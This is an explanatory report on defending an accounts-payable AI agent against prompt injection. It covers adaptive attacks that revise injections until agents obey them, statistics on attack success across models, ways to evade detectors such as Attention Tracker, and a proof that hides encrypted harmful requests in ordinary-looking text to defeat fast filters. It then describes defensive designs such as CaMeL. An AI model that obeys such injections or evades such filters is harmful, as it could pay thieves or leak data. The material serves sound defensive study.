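The lower threshold flags more attacks, but the tired clerk approves almost half of those flagged. If the clerk can read 50 alerts carefully, the two thresholds cost about the same. This capacity therefore matters as much to the choice of threshold as the detector's error rates, and a company can measure it.

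*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people can start reviewing by reflex long before a failure reveals it. A company can check for this sooner by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale, adding a few fake malicious invoices to the review queue and counting how many the clerks stop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking how reviewers' acceptance rates change as they tire and rotating people between tasks. It also advises against giving the review to someone who benefits from approval. In an accounts department, that could be a clerk whose manager counts invoices paid per day.

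### Staff who switch the filter off

People who find the checks annoying may remove them. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and 5 per cent automatically approved all of them. These figures concern permission requests rather than input-filter alerts, and a programmer can change such settings more easily than a clerk can, but they suggest how people respond to frequent interruptions.

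If staff turned off the accounts-payable filter for a quarter of all inputs, and attacks were spread evenly, overall detection would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. But staff would probably exempt the suppliers who cause the most false alarms, and anyone who gained control of one of those suppliers' mailboxes could then reach the agent unchecked. A narrow exemption, such as one for a particular standard sentence in a supplier's invoices, leaves less unchecked. In auto mode, Anthropic's software similarly suspends rules broad enough to allow any code to run but keeps narrow ones.

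### False alarms as an attack

An outsider can also cause false alarms on purpose. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that an attacker could make a safety model block a user's legitimate requests. In one version, described in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the attacker alters a template that the user's software adds to every request, and the safety model then rejects most of those requests. The user may not know why the service has stopped working, but inspecting the software's settings can reveal the altered template.

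With the accounts-payable agent, this attack would be easier than theft because the text only has to trigger the filter, whereas theft requires the agent to obey it. An outsider gains little by getting their own email blocked, but one suspicious payment reference could hold up a whole day's bank transactions unless the filter checks each transaction separately. The cost rule doesn't cover such attacks because it treats false alarms as accidents that occur at a fixed rate.

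Too many alerts can also wear out the reviewer. Reviewing 500 suspicious emails at 5 dollars each would cost the company 2,500 dollars. Sending them would cost almost nothing, and a real attack might follow. Turan simulated an attacker who hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of approval. When the guard sent 26 per cent, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but sometimes succeeded with more.

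The company can limit both problems by checking each email and transaction separately, so that a flag holds up only the item it applies to. It can also group similar alerts from the same sender, so that a clerk could review 500 near-identical emails together and alerts about other suppliers would not wait behind them.

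## Why no input filter catches every attack

The cost calculations for the accounts-payable agent assume that its filter catches 80 per cent of attacks every day. Catch rates like this usually come from tests with static attacks, which are fixed texts written without regard to the defence. But a thief whose email doesn't work can mount an adaptive attack by revising the email in response to the defence and trying again.

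### Attacks revised after each failure

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of revising injections, using web pages from BrowseSafe++. They gave 1,024 tasks to each of seven agents, which worked in a sandbox with invented files and messages. Each test began with the original injection. If the agent resisted it, one language model analysed the agent's behaviour, another rewrote the injection, and the agent restarted the task from the same point. The test ended when the attack met a preset goal or had failed 64 times.

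The original injections succeeded in at most 4 per cent of tasks. After revision, the average success rate across the seven agents was 78.79 per cent, ranging from 30.66 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95.41 per cent for Kimi K2. No detector protected these agents, so the figures measure how often attacks succeeded against the agents, not how often a filter would miss them. Attacks that had to make the agent change something, for example by making a payment, succeeded less often than attacks on its answer. Against Sonnet 5, the rates were 7.90 per cent and 40.57 per cent respectively.

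Chen and colleagues also ran the test on one agent, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard.

| Attack success | No filter | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Within 64 attempts, attacks that change something | 82.1% | 66.7% |

The detector blocked 94.5 per cent of the pages with original injections, but against revised injections it mostly delayed the attacker. A buyer who tested only the original injections would have overestimated it. Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded, 848 did so on pages that the detector had passed. The user might not notice an attack either, because the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something.

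The program that revised the injections had more information than most thieves would. After each failure, it received a record of the agent's actions and the parts of the goal still unmet. Someone who emails a false invoice learns only whether a reply or a payment arrives. But a thief who knows which detector and model a company uses may be able to test emails on his own copies of both first, and the company would never see the failed attempts.

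Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that several published defences did far worse against adaptive attacks than in their developers' own tests.

### How repeated attempts add up

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure gains from trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

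`1 − (1 − p)^k`

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. In the accounts-payable example, the filter passes 20 per cent of malicious emails. If the agent obeys one in ten of those, each malicious email has a 2 per cent chance of success, and there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one in 50 succeeds.

Some developers now report attack success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. The table compares these results for four Claude models with the values the formula gives. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

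| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rates are lower because the attempts are not independent. Almost any attack succeeds in some test scenarios, while nearly all attacks fail in others. If every attack succeeded in 5 per cent of scenarios and none succeeded in the rest, the attack success rate would be 5 per cent whether the attacker made one attempt or a thousand.

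An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula predicts. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, the original injections succeeded in 1.4 per cent of tasks. At that rate, the formula predicts about 10 per cent for eight attempts, but the revised injections reached 60 per cent. The formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the effect of repeated attempts alone, and a company can't treat its result as an upper limit.

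Newer models are harder to attack. According to Schneier, attacks on Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it covers. OpenAI's August update to the GPT-5.6 system card gives averages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks but 3.77 per cent of indirect ones.

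Each rate applies only to the test that produced it. In the comparison above, 0.5 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, but 7.03 per cent succeeded in a coding environment where the attacker adapted, as VentureBeat reports. Results for Opus 4.6 varied even more. It resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test. Willison (2026) describes an email assistant built on Opus 4.6 that strangers tried 6,000 times to trick into revealing a secret, without success. If each attempt had even a one in 1,000 chance of success, and the attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded.

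Willison takes this as a sign that training has made such attacks much harder. But the assistant had to keep only one secret, and its instructions told it not to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email. The security company Gray Swan ran a larger public competition with government institutes and several AI developers. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, and they succeeded at least once against every model.

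### Raising the attacker's cost

A filter that only delays attackers can still be useful if each attempt takes effort or risks detection. BrowseSafe-Guard raised the average number of attempts per attack from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each attack that never succeeded as 64 attempts. The increase matters little to an attacker whose program writes the revisions, but more to a thief who has to send each version to a real company and may be noticed.

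Suppose a clerk reviews every flag at once, recognises every attack and blocks its sender. In the example above, each of the thief's emails has an 80 per cent chance of being flagged, a 2 per cent chance of success, and an 18 per cent chance of reaching the agent without effect. The thief needs a success before the first flag, and the chance of that is:

`0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80) = 2.4%`

Without the clerk's response, sending 50 emails gave the attacker a 64 per cent chance of success. With it, he has a 2.4 per cent chance from each address, however many emails he planned to send. He can start again from a new address, though, and would need about 28 addresses to reach an even chance. The clerk must also find his emails among roughly 100 false alarms a day. Blocking senders automatically would be faster, but it would cut off honest suppliers whenever the filter wrongly flagged their emails.

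### Retraining on new attacks

Developers can also add each new attack to the training data. A detector trained only once would gradually fall behind, because the attacks on live websites change. Chen and colleagues found that role manipulation, one of the types in their collection, grew from 21.4 per cent of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

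OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do. It trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries many approaches and training favours those that succeed (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). The model attacks a simulated agent, observes the response and refines its approach. OpenAI reported that the model had found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

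OpenAI claims that this can steadily reduce the risk but says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. Both can be right, because retraining closes the gaps that someone has found, but a company remains exposed between the first use of a new attack and the next version of its filter.

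### The same words from a supplier and a thief

Some attacks would get past a filter even if its developers had collected every attack ever written, because nothing in their wording is suspicious. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective attacks on real products increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretexts. Early injections gave the agent an order. As models learned to resist such orders, attackers began to give plausible reasons for their requests.

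OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. It reads like a colleague's message about a reorganisation, lists some routine tasks and claims that the assistant has permission to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about a process for new employees. A check that compared the agent's action with the user's request might have missed the attack, because handling employee information seemed to be part of the task.

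OpenAI says that systems that classify inputs as malicious or harmless usually do not catch fully developed attacks of this kind. It argues that detecting such an attack becomes as hard for these systems as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI gives no detection rates, so its claim about existing filters rests on its experience, but its argument about missing context is easier to test.

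Suppose Baker Ltd writes that it has changed banks and gives a new account number. A thief can send the same message with his own account number. If the filter receives only the text, it has no basis for scoring the two differently. If a company gets 100 such notices a year and two are false, passing them all lets both false ones through, while flagging them all also stops 98 honest ones. A better model or a different threshold would not help, because the text does not show which notices are false. The same is true of a false invoice that contains no instructions. Even an email that does contain instructions can look routine, as the one in EchoLeak did.

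Giving the filter more context, such as the sender's address, the supplier's record and earlier correspondence, would catch a thief who writes from an unfamiliar address, but not one who has taken over Baker Ltd's mailbox, because the address and the earlier correspondence would be genuine. Only the phone check that accounts departments already use for changed bank details would expose that thief.

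According to Nolan, OpenAI also advises users to give agents specific instructions. The AutoDojo tests support that advice, since attacks succeeded far more often on open-ended requests.

### Attacks on the filter itself

Giving the safety model more context can create another problem, because outsiders may have written some of it. Anything the safety model processes can affect its judgement, so an attacker can write text intended to influence both the safety model and the agent.

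Like the agent, a generative judge is vulnerable to injection because it receives its policy and the suspect text in one sequence. An attacker can therefore aim an injection at the judge's verdict. When Chen and colleagues used a model to evaluate their agents' behaviour, they guarded against this by telling it that all the material it received was untrusted evidence and could not change the rules. Such a warning may help, but it can't enforce a separation between the policy and the suspect text.

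A small classifier does not follow instructions in the text it checks, but an attacker can change the text until the classifier gives it a lower score. The injection must still work after these changes, and the two aims might conflict. Jia and colleagues tested this on Attention Tracker, a detector that uses signals from inside a language model. When a language model predicts a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that affects how much that earlier token contributes to the prediction. Attention Tracker looks for a shift in these weights from the user's instruction to an injected one.

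The researchers revised injections so that they would avoid detection and the model would still follow the injected instruction. They used two sets of tests, one built from seven language tasks and the other from multiple-choice questions.

| Injections missed by Attention Tracker | Language tasks | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 0% | 69% |
| Adaptive attack, revising only the text before the injection | 66% | 100% |
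| Adaptive attack, also revising the injected instruction | 96% | 100% |

Every revised text that avoided detection also made the model give the answer the attacker wanted. The adaptive tests were small, with 50 cases in the first set and 25 in the second, and used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker also had full access to the model and the detector, which an outsider would not have against a company's private filter. The results are still evidence that disguising an injection well enough to pass a filter does not necessarily stop it from working on the agent.

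A company can make evasion harder by using several checks that examine different things. Chen and colleagues had models classify each web page in three text formats. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.70 per cent of attacks in its best format, and 87.68 per cent when a flag in any of the three formats counted. But a harmless page then has three chances of causing a false alarm, and an attacker can still revise a text to try to get past all the checks at once.

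### A proof about fast filters

All these failures involve particular filters, and a better one might avoid them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models, no fast filter can work. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The language model is powerful, and some prompts make it produce harmful output.
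- Harmless prompts vary widely, and a simple generator can produce them.
- The filter must let almost all of these harmless prompts through.
- The filter's developers can send prompts to the model during training, but in use the filter does not have full access to the model's internal workings.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve.

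For any such generator of harmless prompts, Ball and colleagues construct a language model and a second generator, about as fast as the first, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the two generators' prompts apart, so it would flag about the same share of harmless prompts as harmful ones.

The proof uses a puzzle proposed by Rivest and colleagues in 1996. The solver has to calculate:

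`r^(2^t) mod n`

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. The solver starts with *r* and squares it *t* times, taking the remainder each time. With *r* = 2, *n* = 33 and *t* = 5, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't speed up the work.

The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Since 33 is 3 × 11, the creator calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Dividing the exponent, 2⁵ = 32, by 20 leaves a remainder of 12, and 2¹² mod 33 is also 4. The shortcut saves no work with numbers this small. With primes hundreds of digits long and *t* equal to a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings in sequence, while the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications.

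Next, Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in ordinary text. A language model uses random bits to choose each token according to its probabilities. If two openings for an email are equally likely, for example, one bit can decide between them. Ball and colleagues replace the random bits with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's answer. These bits look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the finished text looks like a harmless prompt.

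The constructed model works backwards from the text to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still pick out the harmful prompts, it could be used to quickly tell puzzles from random bits, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzles are hard.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to much slower filters when the model has been set up to work with the attacker using a shared secret key. This might happen if someone tampered with the model before a company obtained it. In that case, under a weaker cryptographic assumption, even a filter that uses more computing time than the model can't distinguish the prompts.

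### Filters that rewrite prompts

A filter might rewrite every prompt instead of trying to recognise the harmful ones. Changing the wording could destroy a hidden message while preserving the prompt's meaning. Ball and colleagues use a connection to watermarking to show that this can fail too. A watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in a model's text to prove later where the text came from. Some watermarking methods are designed to survive editing.

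According to the theorem, if a watermark survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can use the same method to hide a harmful request that survives them. There is then a model that will find and act on the request, even after an efficient filter has rewritten the prompt with edits from that class. The theorem does not cover filters that make more drastic changes. For example, a filter could reduce an invoice to a supplier, an amount and a date, but it would then lose any other detail the agent needed.

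### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that there are models for which fast filters fail, but not that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any other model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way, since it searches its input for puzzles and follows the instructions inside them. The theorem also gives no failure rate, so a company can't use it to estimate how many malicious invoices its filter will miss.

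The researchers conclude more broadly that filtering harmful inputs without access to a model's internal workings is impossible in principle. That is true of a filter that has to work for every possible model, but the proof doesn't rule out one that works for a particular model. They argue that flaws which once looked artificial have later caused real losses, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, that took more than 60 million dollars. The precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show that the constructed model is typical.

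A capable model can interpret text that a small filter can't. The attacker who obtained tokens from Bankr wrote his order in Morse code, which Grok decoded. A filter trained on plain English might have passed the message because it couldn't interpret it. Developers can add Morse code to the filter's training data, but a more capable model will usually understand some other forms of text that the filter doesn't.

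### Stronger filters

The first theorem doesn't cover a filter that runs for as long as the main model, because such a filter has time to solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues object that this raises the question of who checks the filter, and that a company with a trustworthy model of equal ability could use that model instead of the untrusted one. The objection is weaker for the accounts-payable agent. Judging one email is a narrower task than running the whole process, so the company might reasonably pay for two capable models.

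Anthropic's results suggest that better protection can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. The company tested its browser agents against a program that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each environment. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6 per cent with its older safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. For Opus 5, no attacks succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

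Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent, even if the scenarios are representative. Anthropic was also testing its own products. The figures reflect both the model's resistance and any safeguards around it, so they don't measure how well an input filter would protect a different agent.

### Signals from inside the main model

The theorem on fast filters does not cover a detector with full access to the main model's internal calculations. Such a detector could leave the slow work of solving the puzzle to the main model and check those calculations for signs that the model had found a hidden request. By then the model would already have processed the text, so the software would have to stop the model before it called a tool.

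Jia and colleagues defeated Attention Tracker even though it uses the model's internal signals. They tested one method on a small model, with an attacker who had full access, so their result doesn't rule out a better detector. A company that rents its main model usually can't try this approach itself, because it receives the model's output but not its internal calculations. The provider would have to build the detector and run it alongside the model.

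## Limiting the damage when a filter misses

A false invoice in Baker Ltd's name might pass the filter with hidden text telling the agent to pay a thief's account. David C advises designers to plan for such failures and to rely more on deterministic safeguards (fixed rules that a conventional program enforces) than on keeping malicious content away from the model. A company should assume that an attacker who can get text to the agent can make it do anything its tools allow.

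He also passes on a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Baker Ltd may send an invoice and ask for the payment date, but it may not order payments or look up other suppliers, so an agent that has read Baker Ltd's email shouldn't be able to either. The accounts-payable agent breaks this rule because it reads suppliers' emails and also has access to the payment tool. The company can come close to the rule by having the model propose payments and conventional software decide whether to make them.

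### Permissions and payment limits

The company can start by removing every permission that invoice processing doesn't need. A read-only account already prevents the agent from changing a supplier's bank details. The lookup tool could return only the record of the current invoice's supplier, so that hidden text can't make the agent collect the whole supplier list. The agent needs no tool for deleting invoices. These limits hold whatever the hidden text contains, but the agent must still be able to request payments.

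A payment limit caps the loss when a filter misses an unsafe input. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits the refunds each customer can receive, even if the employee believes a false claim.

A thief could get around a limit of 5,000 euros per payment by sending ten false invoices for 4,200 euros each. A second limit of 10,000 euros a day on payments to new or recently changed accounts would let two through and hold the rest, so the thief would get 8,400 euros that day instead of 42,000. The payment system has to keep the running total, because hidden text could mislead the agent about it. The second limit could also delay payments to honest suppliers with new or recently changed accounts, because the two false payments would use up most of that day's allowance.

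### Accepting only the fields a payment needs

A payment needs only a few facts from an invoice that may run to several pages, such as the amount, invoice number and due date. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, observe that tool outputs usually contain more than the agent needs, and that the necessary data has a predictable format. In their design, a model specifies what data it expects from a tool, in what format and within what limits. A language model then extracts only that data from the output.

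This works less well when the agent needs free text, for example to summarise an email, because the injection may be in the text itself. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second check, which gives the tool output to a model and detects any attempt to call a tool. If the model attempts a call, the software rejects the output or has the model remove the words responsible. With both measures, attacks on three open models succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on average, but the test used only three fixed attacks.

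In AgentSys, Wen and colleagues separate the two jobs more strictly. The main agent lists the fields it wants and their types before it calls a tool. A short-lived worker agent reads the tool's output and returns those fields, and the main agent never receives the rest. On AgentDojo, this separation alone cut the attack success rate from 30.66 to 2.19 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.54 to 56.10 per cent. The software checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a common data format, so a text field can still contain an instruction.

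An accounts department can be stricter and use a conventional program to check that the amount is a positive number and the invoice number is one letter followed by six digits. These checks would block an instruction to the agent in either field, but they wouldn't catch a false amount, such as 42,000 instead of 4,200. The program would also discard useful remarks, such as a note that Baker Ltd has agreed to a discount for damaged goods. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) notes that converting text to structured data removes context, so agents sometimes complete fewer tasks.

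### Paying the account on record

Bank account numbers have a strict format too, but the thief's account fits it as well as Baker Ltd's. The safest payment tool therefore doesn't accept an account number at all:

`schedule_payment(supplier_id=1042, invoice_id="B204117")`

The payment software looks up supplier 1042 and pays the account on record. Hidden text in the thief's invoice can't redirect the money to a new account, even if the agent obeys it completely, because the payment order has no field for an account. The software can also compare the amount with the purchase order and hold the payment if they differ.

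A thief could still try to get his account into the supplier record, which is fairly easy if the company lets its agent create records from invoices with only a quick approval by a clerk. Staff should enter new bank details only after the usual phone check, and the agent should have no part in this. A genuine supplier could also still commit fraud. If Baker Ltd bills for goods it never delivered, the account is correct, and only checking the invoice against delivery records would reveal the problem.

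### Approval by a person

A clerk can approve payments before they go out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* discusses this kind of approval for an email assistant and warns against exempting actions that look safe. An email to a colleague can't leak data outside the company, but it could ask that colleague to approve a payment or ignore an alert. Even a careful reviewer might miss data hidden in invisible characters. The paper also warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

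The accounts department can reduce the number of approvals by requiring them only for new or changed bank accounts, large amounts and invoices that don't match an order. The approval screen should show facts from the company's own systems instead of the agent's explanation. These facts could include the date the bank account last changed and the supplier's usual invoice amount. They can help a clerk catch an unusual payment, but probably not a false invoice that matches a real order and a normal amount.

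### Logs

Logs can reveal an attack while the thief is still experimenting, although they don't stop a payment. David C recommends recording tool calls and possibly the model's full inputs and outputs. He expects attackers to need several attempts, so failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. If the system refuses a payment because it has no matching order, staff should investigate promptly, since an honest invoice rarely leads the agent to request such a payment. FINOS says that statistical analysis of many interactions can also expose coordinated attacks that no single record would reveal.

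The log needs protection because it contains suppliers' data. It also preserves the attacker's text, so a language model that later summarises the log would be exposed to the same injection.

### Guarding the point where data leaves

The agent might also email the supplier list to the thief, which none of the payment checks would prevent. OpenAI analyses this kind of theft in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so a company can guard the sink even if it can't recognise every malicious source.

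OpenAI's check at the sink, Safe Url, is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to complete the task. Safe Url also covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches in its research tool. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model's training leads it to refuse, but it gives no figures for how often Safe Url catches the rest.

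The accounts-payable agent can have a simpler check, since its replies to suppliers are predictable. The email software could fill in a fixed template with the invoice number and payment date, and send the reply only to the address on record. It could hold any other email for a clerk.

### Six designs that separate reading from acting

These checks all sit outside the agent's model, which still reads the attacker's words. Instructions to the model offer limited protection. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested defences such as paraphrasing retrieved text before the agent reads it, against injections disguised to fit the subject area. Paraphrasing worked better than screening with Llama Guard 4, but no prompting-based defence removed the risk in finance tasks.

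*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* instead proposes designing agents so that once they have read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, at least in part.

| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the injection is in the request | Developers must foresee every action |
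| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the values in a planned call, such as an amount | The agent can't add steps after reading the data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer for its own document | The task must divide into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | Falsify the text or values that the second model returns | The planning model works without reading the data |
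| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the software runs it on outside data | Falsify values inside the program | The model must write a correct program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request once it has served its purpose | Act through data that remains in the context | The model can't refer back to the request |

Map-reduce suits the first stage of invoice processing. In the paper's example, an agent has to find the month's invoices among many files and email their contents to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to classify it as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same result by submitting an ordinary false invoice. The malicious file can't affect the other files or make the agent search for something else.

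The paper supports these designs with reasoning and ten case studies, not measured attack rates. It argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, and recommends agents that can do less.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) extends the dual-LLM design. Nothing in a payment order shows whose words produced it, a problem that Hardy's compiler did not have. CaMeL addresses this by labelling every value with its source. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail.

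Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay Baker Ltd's latest invoice. A planning model receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

```
email   = find_email("latest invoice from Baker Ltd")
details = ask_reader("Extract the amount and invoice number", email)
record  = look_up_supplier("Baker Ltd")
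schedule_payment(record.account, details.amount, details.number)
```

A program called an interpreter then carries out each line. At the second line, it gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return the requested values. The planning model never reads those values, so hidden text in the email can't make it add a line to the program.

The hidden text can still make the quarantined model return a false amount. The interpreter therefore stores every value with a tag, called a capability, that records where the value came from and who may read it. Hardy used the same word to mean permission to use a particular file.

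Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call. The company might write these policies:

| Value | Recorded source or readers | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Account to pay | Supplier database | Allow |
| Account to pay | Supplier's email | Refuse |
| Amount | Supplier's email | Allow up to 5,000 euros |
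| Supplier list | Readable by finance staff only | Refuse to email it to a supplier |

The policies don't depend on recognising an injection, but they can be wrong if a thief has altered a source the company trusts. A false account in the supplier database would get the same tag as a true one.

Formal work supports the basic mechanism. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model of tagged values, that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms that an injection in a dual-LLM agent can't add a tool call but can make an answer wrong.

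It also identifies a gap in systems whose tags follow data but not the choices a program makes based on that data. Suppose a program sends Baker Ltd one of two standard replies, depending on what a confidential note contains. Neither reply includes the note, so neither carries its tag, but Baker Ltd can learn something about the note by seeing which reply it gets.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

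Wen and colleagues compared CaMeL with two input filters and their own AgentSys on AgentDojo. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
| ProtectAI filter | 6.84% | 40.64% | 23.98% |
| PIGuard filter | 0.85% | 43.33% | 16.38% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 29.97% | 33.39% |
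| AgentSys, with all its checks | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as before. PIGuard stopped almost as many attacks and also made the agent less useful, particularly during attacks. AgentSys best balanced security and usefulness, though its developers ran the comparison. Part of its protection comes from language models that check tool calls and remove suspicious instructions. Those models could fail against a new attack, whereas CaMeL's interpreter applies its rules however the attacker words the text.

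*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single model. With CaMeL, the models completed 24.9 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 59.4 per cent, and the average number of tokens per task more than tripled, from 28,000 to 93,700. Small models often wrote programs that the interpreter could not run, and IBM's Granite did so in 68 per cent of tasks.

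CaMeL reduces task completion less for more capable models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial tasks that several agents carried out together. With CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop might be smaller for invoice processing than for these benchmark tasks, because the steps are nearly the same each time. Developers could write and test one program for ordinary invoices, so that no model has to plan the work.

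Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't fully protect a group of agents. One agent may treat an email as untrusted but include part of it in a message to a second agent, which receives those words as instructions. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL so that instructions and outside data travel separately between agents and the data keeps its tags, and none of the attacks succeeded against this version. A company that uses one agent for emails and another for payments would need this kind of separation between them.

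### Who writes the rules

CaMeL relies on the agent's model to write the program, while some other defences rely on it to write the security rules. Xu and colleagues found that a faulty program makes the task fail, but a faulty rule about which actions to allow may let an attack through. In the same test, 676 attacks got past Progent, 435 past IPIGuard and 214 past DRIFT, three defences that depend on such rules or plans. Against agents with no defence, 2,322 attacks succeeded. Within two families of models, larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones under Progent and IPIGuard.

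CapLite instead uses conventional code to derive its rules from the tools' descriptions. Before the model reads any outside data, it chooses every action that changes something. The software then allows a payment only if the user stated the payee and amount in the request, or confirmed them later. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, nor did two further attacks aimed at this design. The agent completed 28.1 per cent of ordinary tasks and used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than with no defence.

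A clerk who asks CapLite to pay the attached invoice would have to confirm the amount, because the request doesn't contain it. With thousands of invoices a month, these confirmations would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. The company could let the software accept an amount from a matching purchase order as well. CapLite also leaves dates and the text of messages unprotected, so an injection could delay a payment or put a false statement into an email to an honest supplier.

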